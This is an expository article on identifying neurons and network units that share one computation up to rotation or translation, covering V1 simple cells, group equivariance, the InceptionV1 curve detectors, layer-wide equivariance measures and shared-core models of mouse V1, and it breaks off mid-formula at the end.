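# Finding neurons that share one computation up to rotation, translation or scaling, and using it to interpret later processing

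## What it means for neurons to share a computation

Many neurons, in brains and in artificial neural networks, compute the same function of their input except for a shift, a rotation, a change of size or some other transformation of the pattern they respond to. For example, one neuron in the visual system fires at a vertical edge near the centre of gaze, while another fires at a tilted edge some way to the left. Shifting and rotating the image by the right amount makes the second neuron respond as the first did to the original image. Researchers look for such copies because brains and large networks have far too many neurons to study one at a time, and a set of copies needs only one explanation. Here, *unit* means a neuron in a brain, or a neuron or channel in an artificial network.

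The classic examples come from the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cerebral cortex to receive signals from the eyes. In *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex* (1959), Hubel and Wiesel mapped single V1 cells by shining spots of light on the retina. In *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (1962), they reported on 303 cortical cells from forty anaesthetised cats. For each cell they looked for its *receptive field*, the part of the visual field where light can change the cell's firing.

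In 233 of the 303 cells, which they named simple cells, the receptive field had excitatory and inhibitory regions side by side, separated by straight parallel borders. Light on an excitatory region raised the firing rate, and light on an inhibitory region suppressed it. Light on both at once had little or no effect, so these cells barely respond to a uniformly bright screen. For cells with a long narrow centre and two flanks, the best stationary stimulus was usually a slit of light just large enough to fill the centre. Cells with only two regions responded best to an edge whose bright and dark sides met exactly on the border. Turning the slit by more than about 5 to 10 degrees usually greatly reduced or abolished the response.

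The *preferred stimulus* of a unit is the input that produces its strongest response, here a slit or edge at one place and one angle. A *tuning curve* plots the response while the experimenter varies one property of the stimulus, such as its angle, and holds the rest fixed. Both terms also apply to artificial networks. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a survey of what neuroscience and AI can contribute to each other, pairs each of these techniques with its counterpart in interpretability research. In an artificial network, the experimenter can also compute the preferred stimulus by adjusting an image until the unit's activation peaks.

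Hubel and Wiesel sorted 116 of the simple cells into six arrangements of excitatory and inhibitory regions. They left the other 117, which they had studied mainly with moving stimuli, unsorted. Every arrangement occurred at all orientations, and no orientation seemed more common than another. The sorting ignored position and orientation, so two cells with the same layout went into the same row of the table even if one preferred a vertical slit and the other an oblique one elsewhere in the visual field. New varieties kept turning up, and Hubel and Wiesel avoided a rigid classification. The rest of the subject is largely an attempt to do the same sorting mathematically rather than by eye, for thousands of units at once.

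### Groups, orbits and a formula for a family

A set of transformations is a *group* if doing any two in a row gives a transformation in the set, and if every member has an inverse in the set that undoes it. Rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group. For example, two quarter turns make a half turn, and a turn of 270 degrees undoes a turn of 90. Shifts of an image by whole pixels also form a group, if one ignores the borders. *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Cohen and Welling, 2016) uses a group called p4, which contains every combination of quarter turns and whole-pixel shifts. Three integers specify each member: the number of quarter turns, the horizontal shift and the vertical shift.

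Take a patch of 3 × 3 pixels and a unit that detects a bright bar along the top row. Let its response be the sum of the three top pixels minus the sum of the three middle ones, or zero if that difference is negative. Call this function $f$. Three more units do the same for the right column, the bottom row and the left column. Nobody has to write three new functions for them. To find out how the right-column unit responds to an image, turn the image a quarter turn anticlockwise, which carries its right column to the top, and apply $f$. In general, a unit whose pattern is the original one moved by $g$ computes

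$$f_g(x) = f(g^{-1}x),$$

where $x$ is the image and $g^{-1}x$ is the image after undoing $g$. A set of units that fit this formula with one $f$ is a *family*. The shared $f$ is its *canonical computation*, and $g$ is all that distinguishes one member from another.

The rule uses the inverse because, to read a moved function at some point, we look up the original at the place that point came from. For a shift by $t$, that place is $x - t$. Cohen and Welling use the same rule to move a feature map (the grid of responses that one filter gives across an image). The inverse also preserves the order of transformations: moving a function by $h$ and then by $g$ equals moving it by the combined transformation $gh$. Without the inverse, the order would be reversed, which matters when the group mixes turns and shifts, because turning and then shifting differs from shifting and then turning.

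The responses of the four bar detectors to four images, in which the bar has brightness 1 and everything else is 0, look like this:

| Image | Top unit (0°) | Right unit (90°) | Bottom unit (180°) | Left unit (270°) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar along the top | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bar along the right | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Bar along the bottom | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Bar along the left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Turning the image clockwise by 90 degrees moves the 3 one place along the row. This is *equivariance*: a transformation of the input changes the activations in a fixed, predictable way. Cohen and Welling write it as $\Phi(T_g x) = T'_g\,\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi$ is the map from input to activations, $T_g$ transforms the input and $T'_g$ transforms the activations. The two operators need not look alike. Here $T_g$ turns an image and $T'_g$ reshuffles a list of four numbers. For any family the formula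 gives the reshuffling at once, because

$$f_{hg}(hx) = f(g^{-1}h^{-1}hx) = f_g(x),$$

so after the image moves by $h$, the unit labelled $hg$ responds exactly as the unit labelled $g$ did before. The same line gives the preferred stimuli: if $x^*$ drives $f$ hardest, then $gx^*$ drives $f_g$ hardest, provided that the transformation carries allowed stimuli to allowed stimuli.

*Invariance* is the special case in which the activations do not change. The largest of the four responses is 3 in every row of the table, so a later unit that takes the maximum gives the same output for a bar on any side. Cohen and Welling consider equivariance more useful inside a deep network, because invariant features lose the information needed to check whether the parts of an object are in the right arrangement.

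The *orbit* of a pattern is the set of patterns produced by applying every transformation in the group to it. The bar along the top has an orbit of four. A vertical bar through the middle of the patch has an orbit of only two, because a half turn maps it onto itself, and a single bright pixel in the centre has an orbit of one. The cells that Hubel and Wiesel found earlier in the pathway, in the retina and the lateral geniculate body (the relay between eye and cortex), resemble that bright pixel. Their receptive fields are concentric, so a slit moved across one gives roughly the same response at any angle. A researcher who counts the angles at which a feature occurs therefore has to know the feature's symmetry before deciding that copies are missing.

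The choice of the top-row unit as the original is arbitrary. We could instead call the right-column unit $f$ and relabel the others without changing any response. The data can still determine the transformation between two members, for instance that one is the other rotated by 90 degrees. "Canonical" here means a reference version chosen by convention.

### How much the formula saves

Suppose a visual area computes 16 different functions, each at 8 angles and 1,000 positions. It then has 16 × 8 × 1,000 = 128,000 units, but only 16 functions to understand. Identifying one unit takes about 17 bits, of which 4 specify its function and the other 13 specify its position and angle.

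The first two numbers come from *A Rotation-Equivariant Convolutional Neural Network Model of Primary Visual Cortex* (Ecker, Sinz and colleagues, 2018), which predicted the responses of 6,005 neurons in mouse V1 from 16 learned features, each available at 8 angles. The paper describes a neuron's position and orientation as nuisance parameters, a statistical term for quantities one must account for but does not want to study. It is much harder to establish whether V1 contains 16 functions, or any definite number, than whether 16 are enough to predict its responses reasonably well. The arithmetic holds only to the extent that the units are copies.

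### Two meanings of "canonical"

Neuroscientists also call a computation canonical when the brain uses the same operation in many places. The best-known candidate is divisive normalization, in which a neuron's response equals its own input divided by a term that includes the summed activity of a pool of neurons. Carandini and Heeger (2011), in *Normalization as a canonical neural computation*, give the equation as

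$$R_j = \gamma\,\frac{D_j^{\,n}}{\sigma^n + \sum_k D_k^{\,n}}.$$

$D_j$ is the input that drives neuron $j$, and the sum runs over the pool. The constant $\gamma$ sets the overall size of the response, $\sigma$ prevents division by zero and determines how soon the response levels off, and the exponent $n$ averages about 2 in V1. The equation accounts for a well-known effect in V1: a cell responds less to stripes at its preferred angle when a second set is laid over them at right angles. The second set would not excite the cell on its own, and it adds only to the denominator. With $n = 2$, $\sigma = 10$ and both contrasts at 20 per cent, the response drops from $400/500 = 0.8$ of $\gamma$ to $400/900$, or about 0.44.

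Carandini and Heeger find that the same normalization equation describes responses in the fruit fly's olfactory system, the retina and several areas of the cortex. *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* adds touch, working memory and decision-making to the list, and treats normalization as a computation that neurons could carry out through various mechanisms.

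Units form a family when they share the whole function from input to response and differ only by a transformation $g$, so that $f_g(x) = f(g^{-1}x)$. Other units share only one step of their processing. For example, a smell neuron in a fly and an edge detector in a cat may both divide their response by the activity of a pool of neurons, but no rotation or shift turns an odour into an edge. Finding copies depends on the first kind of sharing.

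If a V1 cell normalizes, the normalization is part of its $f$, so two cells are exact copies only if their normalization pools and constants match as well as their receptive fields. They may well not match. Song, Ruff and colleagues (2026), in *Neuronal heterogeneity of normalization strength in a circuit model*, start from the observation that normalization strength varies widely among neurons in higher visual areas. Two neurons there could prefer the same pattern at different angles and still not satisfy the formula when a second pattern is present.

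### Copies in artificial networks

Translation is the one transformation that most image networks handle by design. In a convolutional network, a unit multiplies a small patch of the image by a small grid of weights, called a filter, and the network applies the same filter at every position. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a 3 × 3 filter over one input channel has 9 weights however large the image, while a single unit connected to every pixel of a 16 × 16 image has 256. If the image shifts by two pixels, the map of responses also shifts by two pixels, except at the borders. The network stores $f$ once and slides it across the image to compute $f_g$ for every shift $g$.

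Rotation gets no such treatment. Cohen and Welling show that filtering a rotated image gives the same result as filtering the original with the filter turned the other way, and then rotating the output. A single map is therefore not equivariant to rotation. If the network happens to learn turned copies of the same filter, though, the stack of their maps is equivariant, just as the four bar detectors were together and none of them was alone. (Group convolution, the method that Cohen and Welling propose, builds the turned copies in.)

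Without weight sharing, a network has to learn each shifted copy separately. *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* (2026) isolates the effect of weight sharing by comparing a convolutional network with one whose units see equally small patches but have separate weights at each position. The second network's output is in general unaffected by shifts only if all its filters are identical, and it has to learn this from data.

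A fully connected network, in which every unit receives every pixel as input, must also learn to ignore most of the image. Accounts differ on whether it does. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, write that the first layer of such a network, when trained on a visual task, learns many copies of the same feature, a Gabor filter (a small patch of stripes that fades out towards the edge), at different positions, angles and sizes. They mention this as background and report no experiment on it. Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, reviewed earlier attempts and concluded that fully connected networks trained to tell classes apart had not developed local, repeated filters without specially designed regularisation.

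Ingrosso and Goldt's own experiments explain part of the disagreement. They trained a network with 100 hidden units to sort synthetic 28 × 28 images by how quickly brightness varied across them. It reached over 98 per cent accuracy. About half the units developed localised receptive fields, with weights concentrated in one small region, and the other half developed wave patterns spread over the whole image. In further runs with more units, the localised fields together covered the input, and once centred they strongly resembled the filters of a convolutional network trained on the same task. As a control, Ingrosso and Goldt replaced the images with Gaussian noise that had the same pairwise correlations between pixels but no sharp edges. Accuracy fell only slightly, but no localised receptive fields appeared.

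Whether shifted copies emerged thus depended on the statistics of the data, and it was not enough for those statistics to be the same across the image. *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields* (2025), which builds on these experiments, likewise notes that artificial systems do not always learn localised filters, even though V1 has them. Natural photographs do have sharp edges, so Olah and colleagues may be right about the networks they had in mind, but a network without weight sharing does not necessarily contain a tidy set of copies.

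Olah and colleagues worked mainly on InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They regard weight sharing as one of the biggest and least discussed advantages they have over neuroscientists, because it gives them one unit per feature where a brain has tens of thousands of shifted copies. Weight sharing already covers translation, so the other transformations remain to be found in InceptionV1. For example, the network contains ten detectors of curves at different angles, and rotating the image around a point approximately reshuffles their responses.

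A *feature* here is a pattern that a unit, or a direction in a layer's activation space, responds to. The definition includes directions because single units often respond to several unrelated things. Some units in image networks do this, and in language models it is normal. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* cites estimates that between 0 and 35 per cent of language model units have a single meaning. A common explanation is *superposition*, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons. Each feature then corresponds to a direction spread over many neurons, so each neuron takes part in many features.

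A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a tool for pulling them apart. It is a second network, trained to rewrite a layer's activations $a$ as a sum

$$a \approx b + \sum_i s_i d_i,$$

where $b$ is a constant, the $d_i$ are directions from a large learned dictionary, and only a few of the strengths $s_i$ differ from zero for any one input. People and language models who judge the results tend to find these directions easier to interpret than the original neurons. For the search for copies this means that the members of a family may be directions, with no single neuron for any of them. The formula does not change: $f_g(x)$ is then the strength of one direction on input $x$.

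Olah and colleagues compare this to reverse engineering a compiled computer program. A compiler often makes a program run faster by *inlining* functions, which means pasting a function's body into every place that uses it. Someone reading the result sees the same block of instructions hundreds of times with a few values changed, but once they recognise the block, they need to work it out only once. The changed values play the role of $g$. The comparison also fits the weaknesses that Olah and colleagues concede. Finding the repeats took them a lot of close study of neurons, and some families lack an expected copy. A copy may also have slightly different wiring or a small exception, which a reader who skips it as a duplicate will miss.

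## Testing whether two units are transformed copies

Two units can look alike in pictures of their preferred stimuli and still compute different functions, so a suspected family needs a test on responses. If the second unit is the first one moved by $g$, it must respond to the moved image exactly as the first unit did to the original. For rotation, Olah and colleagues suggest taking images that make one unit fire, rotating them and checking that the other units fire as expected. In full, the procedure is:

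1. Choose a candidate transformation $g$, such as a turn by 45 degrees, and name the partner that should respond before looking at its responses.
2. Find the centre of the first unit's receptive field and apply $g$ around it. In a convolutional network, all channels at one grid position share a centre. Two neurons in a brain usually look at different places, so there $g$ also has to include the shift from one receptive field to the other.
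3. Collect stimuli that drive the first unit at many levels, from its maximum down to silence, and record its responses.
4. Transform every stimulus by $g$ and record the partner's responses.
5. Compare the two lists stimulus by stimulus, then repeat for the other transformations in the group.

### An error measure and a faulty unit

For a whole family, let $f(x)$ be the list of responses to image $x$, and let $P_g$ be the reordering that $g$ should produce. The equivariance condition is then

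$$f(gx) = P_g f(x).$$

Real units never meet it exactly, and a raw squared difference means little without a scale. A natural scale is the difference we would get by comparing responses to unrelated images. For unit $i$ this gives

$$E_i(g) = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x}\,\big[f_i(gx) - (P_g f(x))_i\big]^2}{\operatorname{mean}_{x,x'}\,\big[f_i(gx) - (P_g f(x'))_i\big]^2},$$

where $x'$ is a second image drawn at random from the same set. An error of 0 means an exact copy. An error of 1 means that the first unit's response to the right image predicts the partner no better than its response to a random one.

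In *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026) also shuffle the pairing to get a chance level, and one of their examples shows why this matters. They took all 65,536 possible 4 × 4 images with two pixel values and measured how completely each image and its rotated copy determine one another. The score was perfect both before and after shuffling, because every image occurs exactly once, so under any pairing each image determines its partner.

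Now take eight units that prefer a curve at 0, 45, 90 and so on up to 315 degrees. Each gives 10 to a curve at its preferred angle, 4 to a curve 45 degrees to either side, and 0 to the rest. The unit at 135 degrees has a fault: it also gives 6 to a curve at 315 degrees. The test stimuli are the eight curves. Turning a curve by 45 degrees should move every response one place along the list, so each unit's partner is its neighbour. The errors are:

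| Turn | 0° | 45° | 90° | 135° | 180° | 225° | 270° | 315° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| by 45° | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| by 90° | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |
| by 180° | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |

The fault appears twice in each row, once where the faulty unit's own response is wrong and once where that response is used to predict another unit's. Only the 135-degree column is non-zero in every row, so the 135-degree unit is the faulty one. As a check on one entry, the two lists differ by 6 on one stimulus in eight, so the mean squared difference is $36/8 = 4.5$. Dividing this by 24, the mean squared difference for random pairs, gives $4.5/24 \approx 0.19$.

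Comparing only preferred stimuli would not have revealed this fault, because the faulty unit responds to its preferred curve as it should. The average over the family, just under 0.05, would nearly have hidden it too.

What counts as a fault also depends on the measure. If the 135-degree unit had the right tuning but fired at half strength, its error would be about 0.27, higher than for the spurious response, yet its responses would have a correlation of 1 with its partner's. Correlation is unaffected by differences in overall strength and resting level, so it is the better choice if a weaker copy still counts as a copy. Squared error is safer if the unit's strength matters to later processing.

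### Patterns that repeat before a full turn

A line looks the same after a 180-degree rotation, so the $P_g$ for that rotation is the identity for line detectors, and steps of 45 degrees give four distinct units instead of eight. Olah and colleagues also report units that repeat after 90 degrees, such as detectors of hatched texture, for which steps of 45 degrees give only two. A detector for an edge with a bright side and a dark side repeats only after 360 degrees, unless it ignores which side is bright.

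Neuroscientists make the same allowance. Oleskiw et al. (2014) rotated each of 51 shapes in eight steps of 45 degrees, discarded the duplicates caused by a shape's own symmetry, and showed the rest at the centre of the cell's receptive field.

Two different transformations can also have the same effect. Olah and colleagues describe units that respond to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other. Rotating the pattern by 180 degrees swaps the two hues, and so does shifting both hues halfway around the colour wheel. Eight hues and eight angles therefore give 64 combinations but only 32 distinct patterns, and a researcher who expects 64 units will wrongly report 32 as missing.

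### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

The most thorough test of this kind on an artificial network examined the ten curve detectors in layer 3b of InceptionV1. In *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues rotated images from the training data and recorded the responses of all ten detectors at once. Each detector's response was bell-shaped around its own preferred angle, and as one detector stopped firing, the next began.

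Photographs come without labels for angle or radius, so Cammarata and colleagues also drew curves and varied both. The best drawings raised a detector's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset, and these drawings matched the preferred stimulus in angle and curvature. The detectors accepted a wide range of radii, and colour or filling made little difference. Tightly bent curves drove a detector over a wider range of angles than shallow ones did, as one would expect, since a tight curve contains more directions. Sharp corners drove it too, but less strongly, and the response grew as the corner became rounder. (*High-Low Frequency Detectors* applies synthetic tuning curves to another family, units that respond where fine texture borders on coarse.)

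These experiments support the claim that the units respond to the same thing at different angles. The evidence on whether they also respond to anything else comes mostly from one unit, number 379. Nick Cammarata sorted over 800 image patches by hand without seeing the activations. Almost all the strong activations came from curves at the right angle. But the unit fires on only about 11 per cent of inputs, usually weakly, and he labelled many of the weak cases "unrelated". When the patches are weighted by how much each level of activation adds to the unit's average output, curves and imperfect curves make up 55 per cent. Cammarata and colleagues attribute the rest to labelling errors and noise. As some evidence for this, they visualised which earlier features had driven the unit and found faint curves in many of the "unrelated" patches.

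The family is also incomplete. Plotted around a circle, the ten tuning curves leave two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. The detectors therefore cannot be evenly spaced at 36 degrees, and no single rotation maps all ten exactly onto one another. For an uneven family, it is better to align each unit's tuning curve on its preferred angle and compare the shapes. Units that respond to curves at two different angles fill part of the gaps, and Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, found more curve detectors as directions in activation space. So a copy that is missing among the units may still exist in the layer.

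Some copies are inexact in the same way as the 135-degree unit above. In the two layers before 3b, curve detectors also respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees. Cammarata and colleagues call these responses echoes. If every member has the same echo, it is part of the shared function and the errors stay at zero. An echo that only some members have makes them inexact copies. Even for the clean detectors in 3b, barely visible changes to a drawn curve can move the activation by several standard deviations. A test with one stimulus per angle can therefore fail a true copy by chance, so it helps to vary the radius and position slightly and average the responses.

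### Measuring a whole layer

Testing units one by one requires already having an idea of which units form a family. Over the past decade, researchers have also tried to measure equivariance for a whole layer at once, usually without knowing how the activations should change when the input is transformed.

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, learned the change from data. They looked for a matrix $A_g$ and a constant $b_g$ such that

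$$\phi(gx) \approx A_g\,\phi(x) + b_g$$

for every image, where $\phi(x)$ is the layer's activations. They began with a hand-designed representation, histograms of edge directions in small cells of the image, where a half turn exactly reorders the entries. Ordinary least squares failed to recover this reordering from 1,000 training images, because the matrix had a million coefficients. A fit that allowed only five non-zero coefficients per row recovered it with zero error.

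Lenc and Vedaldi also tested AlexNet, an early deep network with five convolutional layers. They rotated the image by 90 degrees, applied a learned map to one layer's activations to undo the effect, and let the rest of the network classify the result. Without the correction, 75 per cent of the first guesses were wrong, against 43 per cent on upright images. Applying the map at the first convolutional layer cut the error to 44 per cent, and the error rose gradually to 53 per cent for maps applied at later layers, up to the fifth. A fixed linear map therefore captures most of the effect of rotation, and does so better in early layers. When they fitted AlexNet's activations directly for images flipped upside down, the best maps used up to 25 coefficients per row, so one channel's response to the flipped image was a blend of many others. If channels came in exact mirror-image copies, one coefficient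 per row would be enough. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) criticises the approach because it is limited to affine maps, depends on an optimisation and is hard to interpret.

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, avoided fitting by looking at very small transformations. Turn the image by a tiny angle $t$, run the network, turn the output back by $t$ if it is a grid, and take the rate of change at $t = 0$:

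$$\mathcal{L}f(x) = \frac{d}{dt}\Big|_{t=0}\; \rho_2(g_t)^{-1} f\big(\rho_1(g_t)\,x\big).$$

Here $\rho_1$ transforms the image and $\rho_2$ transforms the output. For an equivariant network, the two transformations cancel and the derivative is zero. The chain rule splits the derivative into one contribution per layer, which shows where the error arises. Across 410 image classifiers, the more accurate ones had smaller translation errors. At equal accuracy, convolutional networks had no smaller translation errors than vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches and have no comparable weight sharing built in.

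The main source of error was *aliasing*, in which detail too fine for a grid of samples shows up as a false, coarser pattern. On a grid of eight samples, for example, a wave of five cycles looks the same as a wave of three. When the five-cycle wave shifts, the false pattern moves the opposite way, and 5/3 times as far. Downsampling layers and the nonlinear functions applied to each activation both cause aliasing. Tests that shift images by whole pixels do not detect it.

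The Lie derivative needs $\rho_2$ in advance, and Gruver and colleagues let it turn the grid or do nothing. They did not let it exchange one channel for another, which is exactly what a rotation does to a family. Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, came closer to a search for copies. For each channel $c$ they turned the image, took the resulting map, and looked for the channel $c'$ whose original map, turned by the same amount, correlated with it best:

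$$\max_{c'}\; S\big(f(gx)_c,\; g f(x)_{c'}\big).$$

If a channel's best match is itself, it is invariant; if the best match is another channel, the two may be transformed copies. In early and middle layers of convolutional networks, rotation equivariance clearly exceeded invariance, so the networks had learned rotated versions of features in separate channels. Training a small network on rotated digits made little difference to this before the last layers.

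Unlike Gruver and colleagues, they found more equivariance in convolutional networks than in transformers, but only in the intermediate layers. After global pooling, which averages over all positions, a transformer scored highest for rotation. The two results are compatible because Gruver and colleagues compared whole networks. Together they suggest that the equivariance of a network's output is a poor predictor of the equivariance of its intermediate layers.

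The most recent of these measures, from Schlesinger and colleagues, doesn't require fitting or assuming a map. They compute the similarity between the activations for every pair of images, do the same for the rotated images, and compare the two tables of similarities using centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA is 1 if the activations have only been reordered, rotated or uniformly rescaled. In a test on point clouds, $1-\text{CKA}$ was 0 for a network that was rotation-equivariant by construction and 0.46 for an untrained one. The Lie derivative measure ranked them the other way round, with 0.9999 for the equivariant network and 0.25 for the untrained one, because the untrained network's output hardly varied with its input and so changed slowly under any transformation. Schlesinger and colleagues were testing their own measure, and the work is a preprint, but CKA's ranking is clearly the right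 one because the first network was built to be equivariant.

### An equivariant layer without copies

None of these layer scores proves that single units are copies. Take one unit $a$ that responds to horizontal bars and another, $b$, that responds to vertical ones. A quarter turn swaps their responses, so they are a family of two. Now replace them with the units

$$p = a + b, \qquad q = a - b.$$

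After a quarter turn, $p(gx) = p(x)$ and $q(gx) = -q(x)$. The layer is still exactly equivariant, a linear map fits it without error, and its CKA is 1. But $p$ fires for both kinds of bar, while $q$ increases for one and decreases for the other, and no rotation turns one function into the other.

More generally, if $f$ is a family and $M$ is any invertible matrix, the mixed layer $h = Mf$ satisfies $h(gx) = M P_g M^{-1} h(x)$. The mixed layer carries the same information as $f$ and also transforms by a fixed rule, but each of its units may be a different blend of the family's members. The family is still present as a set of directions, which is one reason to look for features with sparse autoencoders as well as among single units.

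Sign changes like that of $q$ also occur in ordinary filters. Schlesinger and colleagues give the example of the Sobel filter, which responds to a brightness step in one direction. Rotating the image by 180 degrees rotates the filter's output and reverses its sign. A measure that compares this output with a rotated copy of the original output therefore gives a large error, even though the change is regular.

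Units can also be exact copies without satisfying the condition. For example, if we remove one of eight perfect curve detectors, no reordering of the remaining seven satisfies it, although each is still an exact copy. In that case it makes sense to calculate the error only for pairs in which both units exist, and to report separately how many expected units are missing.

### Errors that come from the test itself

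Rotating an image by an angle that isn't a multiple of 90 degrees requires interpolating between pixels, which blurs fine detail. Bruintjes and colleagues therefore used only multiples of 90 degrees. To measure the effect of the blurring, Schlesinger and colleagues applied CKA to raw pixels, without a network. The deviation was exactly zero at quarter turns and about 0.0001 at the other angles they tested, far below the differences of 0.04 to 0.51 that they were interpreting. They also warn that CKA barely detects this kind of damage, and that a direct equivariance error at the same angles was two to three orders of magnitude larger. The control therefore has to use the same error measure as the test. Drawing synthetic stimuli afresh at each angle avoids most of the blurring.

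Rotating a square picture by 45 degrees leaves four empty corners, and the border between the picture and whatever fills them strongly stimulates any edge detector. To fill a square test patch at every angle, the source image needs sides about 1.41 times as long as the patch, so a 64-pixel receptive field needs a source image 91 pixels wide. Showing the picture through a round window also works. Lenc and Vedaldi allowed for the borders by predicting a 5 × 5 block of cells from a 9 × 9 block.

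If the centre of rotation is off by a distance $d$, rotating by $\theta$ leaves the pattern shifted by $2d\sin(\theta/2)$ from its correct position. For an offset of 5 pixels, the shift is almost 4 pixels at 45 degrees and 10 pixels at 180 degrees. An error that grows steadily with the angle up to 180 degrees suggests a misplaced centre, so it is worth moving the centre and repeating the test before rejecting the family.

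Weak stimuli make the test too easy to pass. Unit 379 outputs zero for nearly nine inputs in ten, so two unrelated units that were zero as often would agree on most random images. Gorton sampled images from ten equal intervals between zero and a feature's maximum, and the same scheme suits a rotation test. In artificial networks it also helps to compare activations before the step that sets negative values to zero, because afterwards a unit just below its threshold looks the same as a strongly inhibited one. The network itself also needs checking. Gorton found that a widely available copy of InceptionV1 differed from the original in one normalisation layer, which changed its behaviour significantly.

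The last error is to test a family on the same images used to find it. Suppose a layer has 500 channels and a researcher picks, for one unit, the partner that correlates best over 30 images. Even if all the channels are unrelated, chance correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.18, and the largest of 500 will typically exceed 0.5. The researcher can avoid this by choosing the partner, the angle and the centre on one set of images and calculating the error on another. Gruver and colleagues found that networks were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and even less so on medical images unlike their training data, so even a family that does match on familiar photographs may not match on other images.

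## Finding shared computations in recorded neurons

The rotation test starts from a pair of neurons suspected of sharing a computation, but in a large recording nobody knows which pairs to suspect. The 6,005 neurons that Ecker and colleagues recorded form about 18 million pairs. Each neuron also has its own receptive field centre and preferred angle, so an image rotated correctly for one neuron is off-centre for most of the others. There is time to show only a few thousand images in an experiment.

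Researchers record every neuron's responses to the same photographs and fit one model to all the responses. They design the model so that two neurons with the same function differ only in the parameters for position and angle.

### Separating where a neuron looks from what it computes

*Neural system identification for large populations separating "what" and "where"* (Klindt, Ecker and colleagues, 2017) begins with a thought experiment. Suppose ten neurons compute exactly the same function at ten known positions. If we centre the images on each neuron's receptive field, we can pool the responses and estimate the function from ten times as much data as we would have if we fitted each neuron separately. In practice we don't know the positions, and the functions are not quite identical, but finding a receptive field is much easier than estimating a function from scratch.

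Their model has two parts. The *core* is a convolutional network that all the neurons share. It turns an image into $K$ feature maps, and $c_{ijk}$ is the value of map $k$ at grid position $(i,j)$. The *readout* is a small set of weights for each neuron, which predicts the response of neuron $n$ as

$$\hat r_n = \sum_{i,j,k} c_{ijk}\, m_{ijn}\, w_{kn}.$$

The mask $m_{ijn}$ selects the positions that affect neuron $n$, and the feature weight $w_{kn}$ sets how much map $k$ contributes to the neuron's response. Because the core is convolutional, shifting the image shifts all the core's maps by the same amount. A neuron that performs the same computation further left can therefore be modeled with the same feature weights and a mask shifted to the left. In the notation $f_g(x) = f(g^{-1}x)$, the mask accounts for the shift $g$, and the core and the feature weights together describe $f$.

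The separation also greatly reduces the number of parameters. With 128 maps on a grid of 64 × 36 positions, a separate weight for every entry would require 294,912 weights per neuron, whereas a mask and a list of feature weights require only 2,304 + 128 = 2,432.

During training, Klindt and colleagues add an L1 penalty, proportional to the absolute values of the mask and the feature weights, which drives many of them to zero. This suits the mask because a neuron responds to only a small part of the image. Since the readout is linear, we could mix two maps, as with the bar detectors $a$ and $b$ earlier, and adjust the feature weights to get exactly the same predictions. The penalty on the feature weights resolves this ambiguity by favoring maps that let each neuron use only a few of them.

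Klindt and colleagues checked this on 1,000 simulated neurons of two types. The types had filters of different average sizes, and the filters also varied somewhat within each type. The fitted model used one of its two filters for each neuron, and each learned filter resembled the average of its type. The exact positions of the filters and masks remain ambiguous, but this is harmless because shifting a filter by one pixel and all the masks by one pixel the other way leaves the predictions unchanged, apart from effects at the filter's edge.

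A second simulation was closer to a real search for copies. Klindt and colleagues took four channels from VGG-19, a network trained to recognise objects, and picked 250 units at random positions in each. They added noise to the responses and fitted the model without giving it the positions or channel labels. With 65,536 images, the model recovered the positions, and the largest feature weight identified the right channel for all 1,000 units. Units in one channel are exact copies by construction, so this shows that the method can find families of perfect copies.

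The bottleneck was locating each neuron's receptive field. In a simpler simulation with one shared filter, a model of 1,000 neurons learned a cleaner filter from 256 images than separate regressions did from 4,096. But the regressions predicted the responses better, explaining 65 per cent of the explainable variance against the shared model's 55 per cent, because the shared model learned the filter before it had accurately located the receptive fields.

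On real data from mouse V1, with three recordings of 103, 55 and 102 neurons, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.50 with the measured responses. The best earlier model reached 0.47, and a model with a single linear filter per neuron reached 0.36. When Klindt and colleagues first estimated the positions with a linear method and kept them fixed, the correlation was 0.42, so fitting position and function together gave better predictions.

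Klindt and colleagues proposed using a neuron's feature weights as a "barcode" to identify its type. But the best models had 48 feature maps, roughly one for every one or two neurons, so the maps hardly summarize the population. They suggested that V1 models could also share features across orientations.

### Sharing filters across angles

An ordinary convolutional core accounts only for translation. *Exploiting Cyclic Symmetry in CNNs* (2016) notes that convolutional networks often learn the same filter several times at different orientations. Two neurons that compute the same function at different angles then use different feature maps, and nothing in the model connects those maps.

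Ecker and colleagues built rotation into their network using Cohen and Welling's group convolution, with eight rotations by multiples of 45 degrees. The first layer learns 16 filters, copies each at all eight rotations, and applies the resulting 128 filters to the image. Each filter produces a map of its responses across the image, labeled by its feature $j$ and its angle step $a$, from 0 to 7. If the image turns by 45 degrees, the contents of map $(j,a)$ also turn by 45 degrees and move to map $(j,a+1)$, with step 7 followed by step 0.

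The second layer is harder, because each of its features has a separate filter for each of the 128 input maps. To make the next rotated copy of a second-layer feature, the network has to do two things:

1. Rotate each of the 128 filters by 45 degrees.
2. Reassign each filter to the map of the same first-layer feature one angle step further on, returning from the last step to the first.

For a copy rotated by $r$ steps, the weight at offset $u$ from the centre is

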